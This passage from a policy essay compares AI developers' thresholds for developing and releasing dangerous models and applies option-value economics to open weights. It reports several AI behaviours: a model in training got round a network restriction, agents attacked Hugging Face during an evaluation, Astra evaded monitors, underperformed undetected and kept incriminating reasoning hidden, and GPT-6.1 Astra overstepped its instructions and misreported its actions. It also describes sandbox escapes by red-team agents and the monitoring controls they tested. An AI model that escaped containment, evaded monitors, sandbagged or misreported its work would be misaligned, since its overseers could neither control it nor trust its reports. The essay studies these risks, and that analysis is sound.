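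GLM-5.3 is the companion's own example of a careful release, and a test of how strict the yellow zone is. Z.AI trained the model specifically to find security flaws, and held back its weights while security partners tested it. Z.AI says the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the test of known software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on that test, though both beat it at turning flaws into working attacks. Z.AI also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds before. Wagner later gave feedback on the framework that Concordia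 and Z.AI wrote together.

Z.AI delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to evaluate the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That gives the maintainers of some important software time to fix flaws the model has already found, but it does nothing about flaws that people will find with the model later, when no one can withdraw it. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 did better than that model on one hacking test and worse on another, so OpenAI would probably not have published GLM-5.3's weights.

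The rule for the yellow zone is ambiguous because "staged release" can mean either access that stops short of the weights or a schedule that ends with their release. If it means a schedule, the yellow line only postpones publication, and only the red line can prevent it.

### Developers without a visible threshold

Less is known about how Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba decide. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but had no framework on METR's list. DeepSeek has published safety findings about its R1 model in a peer-reviewed paper, and Tse and colleagues draw on that paper when they warn that better reasoning makes a model more useful to anyone who gets past its refusals. The findings are evidence of a risk, but they do not set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. No release threshold from DeepSeek or Alibaba has been found, though either company may have one.

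Whatever rules DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI follow in private, their releases affect other developers' decisions. OpenAI measured gpt-oss against their models, and developers with more explicit rules use these published models as the baseline for measuring added risk.

The table lists each developer's rules as of November 2026. Google's limit for weights is inferred from its framework, and OpenAI's from its practice.

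| Developer or framework | Open weights | Closed release | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Below High even after hostile retraining | High or Critical, if safeguards are sufficient | Security controls at High; halt at Critical until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
| Meta | Moderate or lower after safeguards, with tests on a retrained version | Moderate or lower after safeguards, with tests on the model and its tools | At critical, only with validated safeguards |
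| Google DeepMind | Below any capability level that calls for weight security | Deployment measures at each critical capability level | Security measures at the same levels |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (general framework) | No separate rule | Standard measures at green; stronger safeguards and authorisation at yellow | Possible restrictions at red |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI (recommendations for open weights) | Full release at green; restricted or staged at yellow; suspended at red | An alternative to publishing weights at yellow | No separate rule |
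| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None identified | None identified | None identified |

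## Has the development threshold ever stopped a model?

No developer appears to have abandoned a model because it crossed a development threshold. The closest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and began releasing two days later. OpenAI's rules call for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped parts of the work on Astra in August and restarted them as they met its new controls. Meta's upper threshold remains untried because none of its published ratings for Muse models is critical.

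### Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still unreleased. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of testing. A Critical model can exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

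OpenAI had not yet given Astra the rating, so it was arguable whether the halt applied. The company acted as though it applied in part, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and letting the rest continue. The controls included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, encryption, and monitors that read the model's written reasoning and triggered a security response to risky activity. Acting before the result was firm fits an early commentary, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which warned that no tester can draw out everything a model can do and that thresholds must allow for this.

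On 18 August, many Astra jobs still had to be moved to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

Taken literally, the framework would have stopped all development of Astra until OpenAI had worked out a Critical standard. Instead, OpenAI worked out the standard over several weeks and decided job by job which work met it. It could defend this by arguing that a job already running under strict controls had the safeguards the rule was meant to secure. By September, OpenAI was describing Critical as a level that "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release", with no mention of a halt.

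The evidence for the rating came mostly from OpenAI's own experts. In their tests, Astra escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, it scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some answers in training, so the company built a newer version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. While working on those, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

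Results from Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models, were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Both definitions of Critical involve hardened targets, so OpenAI had some grounds to argue for High, but it chose Critical.

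OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra had little practical effect because most of the halt that such a rating calls for was already over. OpenAI had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it gave the rating, though some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. In the same announcement as the rating, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

### The safeguards that let Astra continue

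OpenAI planned for malicious users and for Astra taking unauthorised harmful action. The second danger applies during development as well as after release. To test for it, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and planted tempting security targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

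On 9 September OpenAI qualified this result, adding to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to hide, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

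These findings weaken the case for continuing, because monitoring was one of the controls that allowed the work to resume. OpenAI responded that it relies mainly on the model's alignment and treats monitoring as a second layer. It also required Astra models to pass an alignment test before staff could use them, then restricted their use for a period before making them generally available inside the company as coding agents.

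The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the 3 September release, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released Astra broadly but at first restricted its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a limited set of organisations, through a programme called Daybreak. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new monitors might also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore accepted some disruption to paying customers to release the model at all.

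### Five halts with different causes

OpenAI stopped or withheld work on its leading models five times in 2026, and only one of those halts followed directly from Astra's possible Critical rating.

| Halt | Cause | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause | The Hugging Face attack in July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some for Astra | OpenAI strengthened its training environments and widened monitoring |
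| Pause on some Astra work | The "cannot rule out" finding of 7 August | Astra jobs that fell short of the new controls | Job by job, as each met the controls |
| Hold on the largest run | The attack and Astra's possible rating together | A large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| September pause | A research model reached the internet on 20 September | Training, testing and tool use with the most capable models | OpenAI resumed on 1 October |
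| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | The release planned for October | OpenAI cancelled the release and kept the base model |

The first and fourth halts followed containment failures, and OpenAI would have had reason to order them regardless of the models' ratings. So far, containment failures have stopped more of OpenAI's training than its development threshold has. The threshold depends on what a model can do in a test, but both failures arose from what models did during training or testing.

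None of the halts was complete. After the July attack, OpenAI acknowledged that its pause "did not halt all research". It first stopped research jobs in which a model could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time.

### How the September pause ended

The September accident began when a model in training, which was supposed to work offline, got round a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reported that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Under the rules OpenAI had published in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this alert had that priority, OpenAI missed the deadline by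 about two hours. After stopping the run, OpenAI also paused other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models.

During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, and used them to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its shutdown systems. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit.

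OpenAI decided alone to resume training, and outsiders learned of it on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause exposed real flaws, but the evidence that it lasted long enough comes from OpenAI, which wanted to resume.

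Florida's attorney general asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: no release, more training

OpenAI most clearly separated release from development during the September pause. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to go into ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Astra was a different model from the one that had reached the internet. In tests it went beyond what its instructions allowed without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet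 the bar".

Jain described a trade-off behind the failure. Models can become "lazy" when a task gets hard, and OpenAI wanted this one to be more persistent, but a persistent model is also more likely to exceed its authority.

The imaginary model Larch could not be released because outsiders might misuse it, whereas the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was that it might go beyond what an honest user had authorised. Jain attributed the decision to OpenAI's alignment standard, which is particularly high for models that go to users, and did not cite a capability rating. OpenAI can therefore withhold a model for its behaviour even if its dangerous abilities would not prevent a release.

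OpenAI kept the base model for later versions of GPT-6. A base model comes from the first long stage of training, before reinforcement learning shapes its behaviour, so the same base can produce models that behave quite differently. If the deception came from the later stage, discarding the base would waste an expensive model without removing any danger. OpenAI planned to use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour.

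That defence is incomplete, because OpenAI had yet to investigate the root cause when it decided to keep the base, so it could not be sure the fault lay elsewhere. A model that exceeds its authority is also dangerous inside the company, as OpenAI acknowledges, because it may have access to code and research systems. Holding released models to a higher standard makes sense for misuse, since staff are less likely than the public to be criminals, but less sense for this fault. The general pause probably covered GPT-6.1 Astra until 1 October. After that, the safety of further work depended on the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI had just repaired.

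### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic weakened its stop rule six months before Astra tested OpenAI's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early policies, all of which set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

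The argument for this condition is that if one developer stops while others just behind it continue, the dangerous ability arrives anyway, perhaps from a less careful company. The developer that stopped also loses influence over how the industry handles it. On this view, a pause helps only if the company is far enough ahead to delay the technology itself.

The objection is that a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic has removed its pledge for those cases. If several companies are about equally advanced, each can truthfully say that the others would continue. If they all adopt Anthropic's condition, none will pause, even if each would prefer that they all did. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead.

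The competitive argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already use a rival's hacking model, a second one of equal ability adds little to what they can do. But a rival's model doesn't reduce the chance that Anthropic's own will break out of a test environment, and each additional model that might escape adds to the total danger. OpenAI's clause about rivals has the same weakness.

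OpenAI paused training of its leading models twice within about three months and still released Astra. This is some evidence against the claim that a company would lose too much by stopping alone. But the pauses lasted 11 days and two weeks, so they are weak evidence of what a company would lose by stopping for a year.

In September, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic's own policy currently has no firm requirement to stop, but this is consistent with that call, because a pause by every developer would avoid the competitive problem that makes a pause by one seem futile.

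### Does "continue with safeguards" still differ from the release rule?

Meta's change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and OpenAI's handling of Astra make the development threshold work like the release threshold. At both, the company may proceed once it judges its safeguards good enough, so the development threshold no longer marks a point at which it must give up. The two thresholds still govern different activities and require substantially different safeguards. The release threshold mainly protects against outsiders who would misuse the model. The development threshold protects against theft and the model's own actions, and its safeguards must be in place during training. OpenAI had to isolate Astra's training jobs, encrypt saved copies of the model and monitor its reasoning before any customer had access.

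One argument for conditional rules is that developers can build safeguards, sometimes quickly. In August OpenAI restarted its largest run under new controls three weeks after its first warning about Astra. Part of that work needed the models, since OpenAI used AI agents to find holes in its defences. An absolute ban would have prevented some of the research that made the work safer, unless it exempted safety research, as OpenAI's 2023 framework did. A company under commercial pressure may also abandon an absolute ban once it restricts the company's work, so a conditional rule that the company follows could protect people better.

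A conditional rule has a weakness, which is that it stops development only if the company can fail to meet its conditions. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, praised rules that made development depend on risk assessments "in a prespecified way". OpenAI had specified in advance the level at which Astra would need Critical safeguards, but it worked out many of those safeguards while Astra was waiting for them. A company that writes its standard while a model is waiting will be tempted to require what it can build soon. It also has to keep checking its safeguards, because one that was adequate for one model may be weaker for the next, as Astra's greater control over its written reasoning showed.

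Meanwhile, OpenAI has begun selling products rated Critical. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, the second model with that rating, to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these, 588 were previously unknown, and OpenAI has reported 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers with proposed patches. CNA reported in November that OpenAI would extend access within weeks from the first few customers to everyone it had approved for its most advanced security tier.

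Biology may be a harder test of the upper threshold, because protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer than patching software. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that could help an expert create such a pathogen. It is writing four detailed scenarios, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists on where the model would help most and how to test for it. If OpenAI publishes its required safeguards before a model reaches that level, outsiders will be able to check whether the company meets a standard it did not tailor to that model.

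## Does the irreversibility of release justify a lower threshold for it?

Each time OpenAI halted work on a model in 2026, it could look for the problem, fix it and start again. A company cannot do this after publishing a model's weights, because other people have copies. The usual case for a lower release threshold rests on this difference. Economists developed a precise version of the argument in the 1970s, for decisions about wild land and roads.

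### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a piece of wild land that its owner could develop but never restore. The land's value in its natural state is uncertain, and people will learn more about it later. An owner who preserves the land for now can still develop it after learning more, so preserving it has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. This is the gain from being able to act on what one learns, and it exists even for an owner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

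Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He showed that a planner who decides as if each uncertain quantity were certain to equal its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example in which a government can clear a forest for farming or keep it. If the government keeps the forest for one period, it then learns what the forest is worth. Clearing it at that point gives a total of 140 in either case, while continuing to keep it gives 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. If the two cases are equally likely, waiting to decide is worth 230 on average (320 or 140), and committing at the start to keep the forest forever is worth 190 (320 or 60). Waiting is worth more only because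 the government can still clear the forest if it turns out not to be valuable.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, like clearing a forest. An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve publishing if it looked better than never publishing. A stricter test asks whether publishing now is better than waiting, which includes the chance to publish later. This raises the bar without forbidding irreversible choices, and the increase may be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value, the value of waiting to learn more, mattered much less than basic questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year was worth more than three-quarters of what they would pay for the improvement.

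### An illustrative example

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument might apply to Larch, the imaginary hacking model. Its developer looks five years ahead and counts a benefit in the fifth year the same as one today. Each year, Larch brings 10 units of benefit if the weights are open, 8 if the developer sells access but keeps the weights, and 3 if only staff use it. With probability p, Larch is dangerous, and a dangerous Larch in public hands causes 100 units of harm a year.

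The developer discovers any danger at the end of the first year. It can then withdraw a closed or internal model, but not published weights. An internal model harms the public only if somebody steals it. A dangerous internal model has a probability q of being stolen, and the theft causes the full five years of public harm, or 500.

| Choice | Result if Larch is safe | Result if Larch is dangerous | Expected value |
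|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 50 | 50 − 500 = −450 | 50 − 500p |
| Closed release | 40 | 8 − 100 = −92 | 40 − 132p |
| Internal use only | 15 | 3 − 500q | 15 − p(12 + 500q) |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the chance of theft is 5%, publishing the weights is best when p is below 2.7%, closed release is best from 2.7% to 26%, and internal use is best from 26% to 41%. Above 41%, the developer should stop. The threshold for open weights is low because publishing gains only 10 more than closed release if Larch is safe but loses 358 more if it is dangerous. Publishing is better than closed release only if Larch is at least about 36 times as likely to be safe as dangerous.

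Closed release exposes the public to a dangerous model until the developer withdraws it, which is a good reason to be stricter about closed release than about internal use. This reason doesn't depend on irreversibility, since the developer can reverse either choice after a year. The option-value argument supports a separate, lower threshold for open weights, which neither OpenAI nor Meta has written down.

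The internal-only tier is also the most fragile. Once the chance of theft exceeds 7.5%, internal use is never the best choice, because whenever closed release is no longer worth the risk, internal use isn't either. The developer should then go straight from selling access to stopping. This figure somewhat understates the case for internal use, because thieves could also take the weights of a closed model. If they are equally likely to do so, and a stolen closed model goes on doing harm after the developer withdraws it, internal use can still be the best choice until the chance of theft reaches about 11%.

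The example also leaves out the chance to take the irreversible step later, which Arrow and Fisher's argument depends on. If the developer can publish the weights after a year once the model has proved safe, immediate publication is best only if p is below about 0.6%. Between 0.6% and 6.7%, the developer should sell access for a year first, and between 6.7% and 66%, it should keep Larch in-house for a year first. The internal stage now covers most of the range because it lets the developer find out, at little loss, whether to publish. This is the best argument for allowing a company to build what it may not yet release, and it applies only if the company uses the time to find out.

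### How much can a developer learn by waiting?

The result depends most on how much the developer learns in the first year. If it learned nothing, it would never withdraw a dangerous closed model. Closed release would then do as much harm as open release and bring less benefit, so open release would be better whatever the value of p. As the OECD puts it, there is nothing to gain from delay if the ignorance cannot be resolved. If the developer had an even chance of noticing the danger, the threshold for open weights would rise from 2.7% to 5.4%.

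Developers can learn a good deal about a model's hacking or biological skills without releasing it, and a closed release also shows them what customers try to do with it. Neither reveals much about what people could do after retraining the weights, even after a year of selling access. OpenAI tested this directly by retraining its own gpt-oss model as an attacker might. A developer that has run such a test has less to gain by waiting, since it already knows much of what it would learn in that time. But some models can detect when they are being tested, as Apollo Research found with Muse Spark, so even a year of careful testing may miss a danger.

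A different objection is that release is the best way to learn. According to Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is doubtful for AI. Meta argues that publishing weights lets the wider community inspect its models independently, which will improve risk evaluation in general. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* points out that several kinds of research on security, safety and the inner workings of models require the weights, and that closed developers regularly retire models, which makes it hard for other scientists to repeat earlier work.

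If outsiders learn much faster when they have the weights, waiting is worth less. But what they learn after the release can't change the decision about that model and can only improve the decision about the next one. The developer can also get part of the benefit without releasing the model, by giving vetted researchers access to the weights or by publishing a smaller, weaker model first.

Another assumption is that a dangerous model does as much harm in its fifth year as in its first. If defenders could adapt within two years, the harm from open release would be 200 instead of 500, and the threshold for open weights would rise from 2.7% to almost 15%. Adapting that quickly is plausible for a model that finds software flaws, because companies can patch software, but much less plausible for a model that helps people make a new pathogen. The case for a very low threshold is therefore stronger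 in biology than in hacking, although frameworks generally use the same tiers for both.

### What if an equally capable model is already public?

Larch is the only source of danger in the example, but in reality rivals publish weights too, and a criminal who cannot get Larch may be able to download something similar. Supporters of the marginal-risk approach would count only the harm that Larch adds, which depends on how far open models are behind the best closed ones.

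The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks on specific skills. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI had tested, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes similar comparisons for both hacking and general ability in *Open-weight models*.

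| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found the gap in hacking narrowing, but Epoch AI's later figure is at the top of AISI's range. Because the methods differ, these estimates do not show whether the gap has widened since. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. Open models may do better on public tests because developers can train for them.

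If, in the example, Larch is the best model in the world and a rival is certain to publish an equal one in six months, publishing Larch's weights adds only half a year of harm, or 50 instead of 500. Open release is then better than closed release at every value of p, and better than internal use unless Larch is almost certain to be dangerous. The option-value argument becomes very weak, because withholding the weights delays the harm by only six months. This is the strongest objection to a low release threshold, and many companies could honestly raise it.

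This depends on the forecast that a rival will publish, though. If the developer thinks there is only an even chance of this, closed release is again better once p is above about 6%. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models on offensive hacking tasks. A developer that waits can learn, among other things, whether rivals will catch up.

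A few months can also matter a lot. Epoch AI calculated that the average gap in general ability in early 2026 was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI showed that attackers could use GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, to build working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack cost about $1,000, and the attacks worked on six Firefox releases. If Larch could do the same for many more programs, an extra six months would give the makers of those programs time to start shipping fixes faster.

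The marginal-risk argument is therefore stronger for older models than for new ones. A company that publishes a model roughly equal to one already available adds little risk, and Meta could argue this about Muse Spark Open after the release of Kimi K3. A company at the frontier cannot, because nothing equal is available. It has to rely on a prediction about its rivals, and publishing would help make that prediction come true. If each leading developer reasoned this way, the lag could shrink to nothing even though each would have preferred that everyone wait.

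The approach was never meant to settle release decisions on its own. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which proposed it, lists three limits: it doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the added risk, count the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. The last limit matters most here, since a developer can measure marginal risk only for the threats it knows to test for. Waiting is valuable partly because it gives other threats time to appear.

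That paper also shows how quickly the baseline changes. In early 2024 it found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Epoch AI's Firefox result makes that finding look out of date. The paper already found considerable added risk from open models used to make sexual images without the subject's consent. People could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and the models ran on ordinary laptops and phones, so limiting their spread was no longer feasible.

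### What does withholding cost?

In the example, open weights have only a small advantage, with a benefit of 10 a year against 8 for closed release. If the benefit of open weights were 20 a year, the threshold for open release would rise from 2.7% to 16%. A developer that believes open weights are highly beneficial can therefore accept the option-value argument and still publish models that a more sceptical developer would keep closed.

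Some benefits of open weights are hard to get any other way. AISI warns about open models but also notes that people can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Its researchers need weights for some of their safety work. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replied that this was overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a criminal group can.

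*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on an online forum, points out that waiting often uses up part of the benefit and sometimes misses the moment when acting would have helped most. A model that finds security flaws, for instance, is most useful to defenders before attackers have an equally capable one. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the general result holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but not for people who are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. For example, a hospital under attack this week would gain little from a better-informed decision next year.

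The most ambitious form of this objection is that AI's main danger lies in a few companies controlling a technology that everyone else depends on. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warned against "closed" AI and argued for distributing the technology widely, eWeek reported. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* argues in more detail that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do, even when people use it to find information or communicate, whereas people who hold the weights can change its behaviour. It adds that if many products depend on one model, they may all fail in the same way.

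This objection challenges the assumption that withholding weights is the reversible choice. The OECD discusses a similar problem in climate policy. Some people argue for delaying action until the science improves, because money spent on controlling emissions cannot be recovered. But warming continues during the delay, and its damage may also be permanent. If a few companies gained a lead that nobody could later challenge, keeping weights private would resemble delaying climate action. A sound decision would then have to weigh two irreversible harms, and the option-value argument alone would not be enough to determine which matters more.

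But releasing weights is harder to reverse than withholding them, because nobody can recall published weights. A company that withholds its weights can publish them next year, and a government can break up a monopoly or force a company to give others access, though either measure becomes harder as the company grows more powerful. Openness may also do less to spread power than its supporters hope. According to the 2024 paper, it will probably have little effect on the most concentrated markets, computing and specialised hardware. A company with few chips cannot do much with the weights of a very large model.

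Closed release also spreads some of the benefit, because anyone can use the model, although the developer still sets the rules. The concentration argument is therefore strongest against the internal-only tier, where only the company can use a powerful tool. People who oppose concentrated power should want such models to reach the public in some form, or at least want outsiders to know they exist.

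Zuckerberg's argument also suits Meta's interests, and Meta follows it only in part, since it keeps its strongest models closed. On the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg also wrote that foreign developers had an advantage because American developers faced more restrictions on training data, and that limiting access to foreign open models would not work (The Indian Express, 2026). The claim about foreign models is a version of the marginal-risk argument. Like that argument, it is persuasive if the foreign model is as capable as the American one, but much weaker if the foreign model is six months behind.

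### Isn't development hard to undo as well?

The comparison assumes that a developer can stop a project and leave nothing dangerous behind, which may not be true. Someone might already have stolen a copy of the weights. Researchers remember how they trained the model and may move to another company. Rivals who learn that a method works will put more effort into it. The developer may also have used the model's answers to train a smaller one, as Meta did in making Glimmer from Spark, so some of the original's capabilities would remain even if the company deleted it.

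*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests treating reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far people could reverse them if they tried. By that standard, development is partly reversible. Knowledge of a method doesn't fade, but using it to build a model still takes data, skilled staff and a great deal of computing power. A criminal can use released weights the day they appear, without repeating that work. Deleting a model therefore still prevents much of the harm, provided nobody else has a copy.

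Development comes closest to release when the model is stolen. Theft can be worse than release, since thieves are more likely than the average downloader to want to do harm. But a government that steals a model may keep it to itself, which would harm the public less than open release. If a theft does half as much harm as publication, the internal tier in the example disappears only when the chance of theft reaches 15%, instead of 7.5%.

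A company that wants to build a model it is not allowed to release therefore has to show that theft is unlikely. This supports the security controls that OpenAI and Meta attach to their high tiers, but it also suggests a stricter rule than either has adopted, that a company should not be allowed an internal-only tier unless it can keep the chance of theft below a certain level. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause was a rule of this kind. The numbers in the example are invented, and the actual level should depend on the value of internal use. A company that wants a model mainly as a slightly better office assistant should tolerate much less risk of theft than one that needs it to build defences.

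### When the danger comes before release

The harms discussed so far come from outsiders who obtain the model. Loss of control can cause harm without them, as when an OpenAI agent attacked another company from inside a test. In such cases, keeping a model in-house does not stop it from reaching potential targets.

If a dangerous Larch instead acted by itself while the developer was building or testing it, it would do the full 500 of harm whether or not anyone else had access. Every choice except stopping would then carry the same harm, so internal use, which brings the smallest benefit, would never be the best choice. A developer that planned to keep Larch in-house should stop once p is above about 3%, compared with 41% when the only danger was theft. A higher threshold for development than for release would be a mistake in this case, because it would permit the most dangerous stage and restrict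 a later one that adds no harm.

In real cases, release does add to the risk of loss of control, because more copies run in more places with less careful supervision, and nobody can shut them all down. A developer that is confident in its monitoring could reasonably run a model internally that it would not publish. But that confidence has to come from evidence about monitoring and containment, which the option-value argument does not provide. Being able to stop the model at any time is valuable only if the developer notices the problem in time and the model cannot interfere with being stopped.

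AI that speeds up AI research raises the same problem in a slower form. The developer's own staff would use such a model to build its successor, so most of the effect comes from internal deployment. Meta would treat progress as substantially accelerating if, for example, AI models reached the top of new tests within six months of publication, and did so at least twice within 18 months in each of several fields. A company could cause that acceleration without releasing anything. Keeping the model private might even make matters worse, because outsiders could not see how fast it was improving, and the company's lead would grow with each generation.

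Waiting doesn't preserve the choice in this case either, because a developer that spends a year using a model to improve its successor ends up with a more capable model and perhaps less ability to judge it. The forest in the example, by contrast, is unchanged after a year of preservation. A developer could preserve the choice by studying the model without using it for research, but that would mean restricting internal deployment, which a high development threshold allows.

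OpenAI's framework is weakest on this point, because the security controls it requires at its High capability level for AI self-improvement do not limit how the company itself uses the model. Meta's separate test for dangers during development is better suited to loss of control and automated research. For these risks, a threshold based on where the harm begins would apply to internal use before it applied to release.

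## How have other fields allowed research while restricting its publication?

Before AI developers wrote safety frameworks, governments and scientists had tried allowing dangerous research on bird flu, nuclear fission and cryptography while restricting publication of the results. Where the research itself could cause the harm, controls shifted from publication to the research.

### Bird flu: from the manuscript to the experiment

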